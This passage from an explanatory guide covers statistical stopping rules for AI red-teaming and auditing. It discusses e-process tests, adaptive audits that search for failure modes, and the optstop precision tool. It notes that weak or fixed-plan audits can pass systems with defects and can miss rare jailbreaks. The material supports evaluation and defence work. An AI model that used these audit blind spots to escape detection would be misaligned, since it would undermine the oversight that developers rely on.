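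This test does not assume independent attempts, because the claim covers each attempt's chance of success given everything before it. Testers may share methods, and one success may make the next more likely. But rejecting the claim shows only that some attempts had less than a 5% chance of success. A team that tries 73 hopeless attacks in a row will also reject it, without learning anything about better attacks.

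### Audits that choose their own cases

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, design a test to handle that difficulty. An auditor looks for a failure mode, meaning a group of inputs on which an AI system scores below a set threshold. The group must make up at least a set share of all inputs (5% in their experiments). The auditor chooses each new case based on earlier results and bets against two hypotheses.

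- The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found evidence of one.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failure mode within a budget of *m* cases. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit.

Suppose the threshold is 85% correct answers and the auditor bets that the true rate in some group is 65%. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.35/0.15, or 2.33, and each correct one by 0.65/0.85, or 0.76. Four wrong answers in a row would take the stake past 20 and end the audit.

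The auditor can't start betting against their hypothesis until case *m*. An auditor who has found nothing in 30 cases might still find a failure mode by the 40th, and the first 30 results would look the same either way. Zhou and colleagues prove that before case *m*, no valid test is more likely to pass a system that should pass than one that shouldn't. After that, the audit ends when either stake reaches 20. The combined risk of a false conclusion stays at 5% because the two hypotheses can't both be true.

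An auditor usually needs time to find a weak group, and early losses can use up most of the stake. The most successful version of the test therefore splits the stake over many possible starting times. It also adjusts the failure size used in the bets as results come in.

In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated systems that did worse in chemistry, using 448 graduate-level science questions. Accuracy in chemistry was 25% to 40% with the largest defect and 60% to 77% with the smallest. The automated auditor didn't know the subject of any question and could check at most 250 answers. The researchers repeated each setting 100 times.

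Adaptive auditors detected the defects much more often than auditors that followed a fixed plan. An auditor that knew where the defect was could detect it with as few as 15 to 25 answers. When there was no defect, no method reported one, and every method usually passed the system. The better auditors took longer to pass it because they were better at finding the questions it did worst on.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. With a threshold of 83%, the same version of the test again detected the problem most often. The auditor had no access to the categories but still chose mostly from those with low agreement.

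The most important result for red teams is that the fixed-plan auditors often passed systems that had a defect. These passes were not statistical errors, because the auditor's hypothesis concerns one strategy, and those strategies could not find the defect. A pass shows that the system is robust only if the auditor is strong enough to end up in a failing group whenever one exists. Zhou and colleagues prove that for such an auditor the two hypotheses become exact opposites, but only as the budget grows without limit. With a budget of 40 cases, the strength of the auditor remains a matter of judgment.

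Inputs that jailbreak a well-defended model probably make up far less than 5% of all inputs, so a system could have no failure mode in this sense and still have many jailbreaks. When an auditor writes its own test cases, its conclusions apply to that mix of cases, which may differ from the inputs the model receives in use. Both experiments used automated auditors, so nobody has yet shown how well the method works with human red-teamers.

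### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Once a campaign has produced a set of attacks, the developer may want to know how often they work on the next version of the model. That calls for a precise estimate of a success rate, and new discoveries no longer matter. The UK AI Security Institute released a tool for this kind of measurement in 2026, called optstop. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes its two stopping rules:

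- Precision: stop when the credible interval, the range that probably contains the true rate, is narrower than a set width. A width of 0.05 means about 2.5 percentage points either way, by default with 97% probability.
- Stabilisation: stop when further data have almost ceased to narrow the interval.

The tool applies these rules to repeated runs of a single task and to whole groups of tasks. If neither rule applies, the evaluation runs to its planned end.

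Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, with three kinds of scoring and three levels of performance. Each task was run ten times, for a total of 1,980 runs in one setting and 2,000 in each of the others. Pilditch completed every run and recorded where the tool would have stopped. It would have saved between 57.2% and 97.3% of the runs, with an average of 81.1%. Stopping early would have changed the scores by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.022 at most. For pass-or-fail scoring, which most red teams use for jailbreaks, the average saving was 73.3%.

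When attacks rarely succeed, nearly all early results are failures and the interval narrows quickly. The campaign could then end before finding the few successes the developer may most need to know about. So when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target.

A simpler calculation than the tool's own shows how much this helps. If every success rate is equally likely at the start, 68 failures in a row are enough to make the 97% interval narrower than 0.05. With the factor of five, it takes 348. This reduces the risk of stopping too early, but a campaign can still miss rare jailbreaks, since a model that breaks once in a thousand attempts would show no success in 348 attempts about 71% of the time. The nine settings didn't test the safeguard, because their lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch validated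 it separately.

The intervals can be too narrow. In one set of simulations of pass-or-fail scoring, intervals that should have contained the true value with 94% probability did so only about 80% of the time.

The tool assumes that the tasks in a group are interchangeable and come in random order. Pilditch warns that choosing tasks in response to earlier results, or changing the model during the evaluation, may invalidate the decision to stop. Testers in a live red-teaming campaign constantly choose attacks based on earlier results, so the tool is best for rerunning a fixed set of attacks on a fixed model. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, which introduces the tool, suggests trying it first on completed evaluations, then running it alongside a full evaluation, and only then allowing it to stop one.

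### Matching the rule to the decision

A team can use several of these rules in one campaign, such as a cost rule to end the search and a precision rule for the reruns afterwards. It should choose them before the first round, because a team that picks its rule after seeing the results can justify stopping at almost any point.

| What the team has to decide | Rule | When to stop | What it depends on |
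|---|---|---|---|
| When to take a single action that should coincide with the last success | Odds rule, repaired if rounds are dependent | At the first success that the rule accepts | Good estimates of future chances and a known last round |
| Whether more testing is worth paying for | Cost against value | When no way of continuing is worth its cost | Future chances, and a realistic value for a discovery |
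| Whether findings still reveal new families | Good-Turing | When families seen once, divided by findings, fall below a limit | Independent findings from an unchanging source |
| Whether many families are left | Capture-recapture | When the estimated number left falls below a limit | Independent teams, and families that are equally easy to find |
| Whether attempts succeed less often than a stated rate | E-process | When the stake reaches 20 | Bets that use only past results, and attacks worth trying |
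| Whether the model fails on a sizeable group of inputs | Adaptive audit | When either stake reaches 20 | A strong auditor, if a pass is to mean that the model is robust |
| How often known attacks work | Precision rule | When the interval is narrow or has stopped shrinking | Interchangeable tasks in random order, and an unchanged model |
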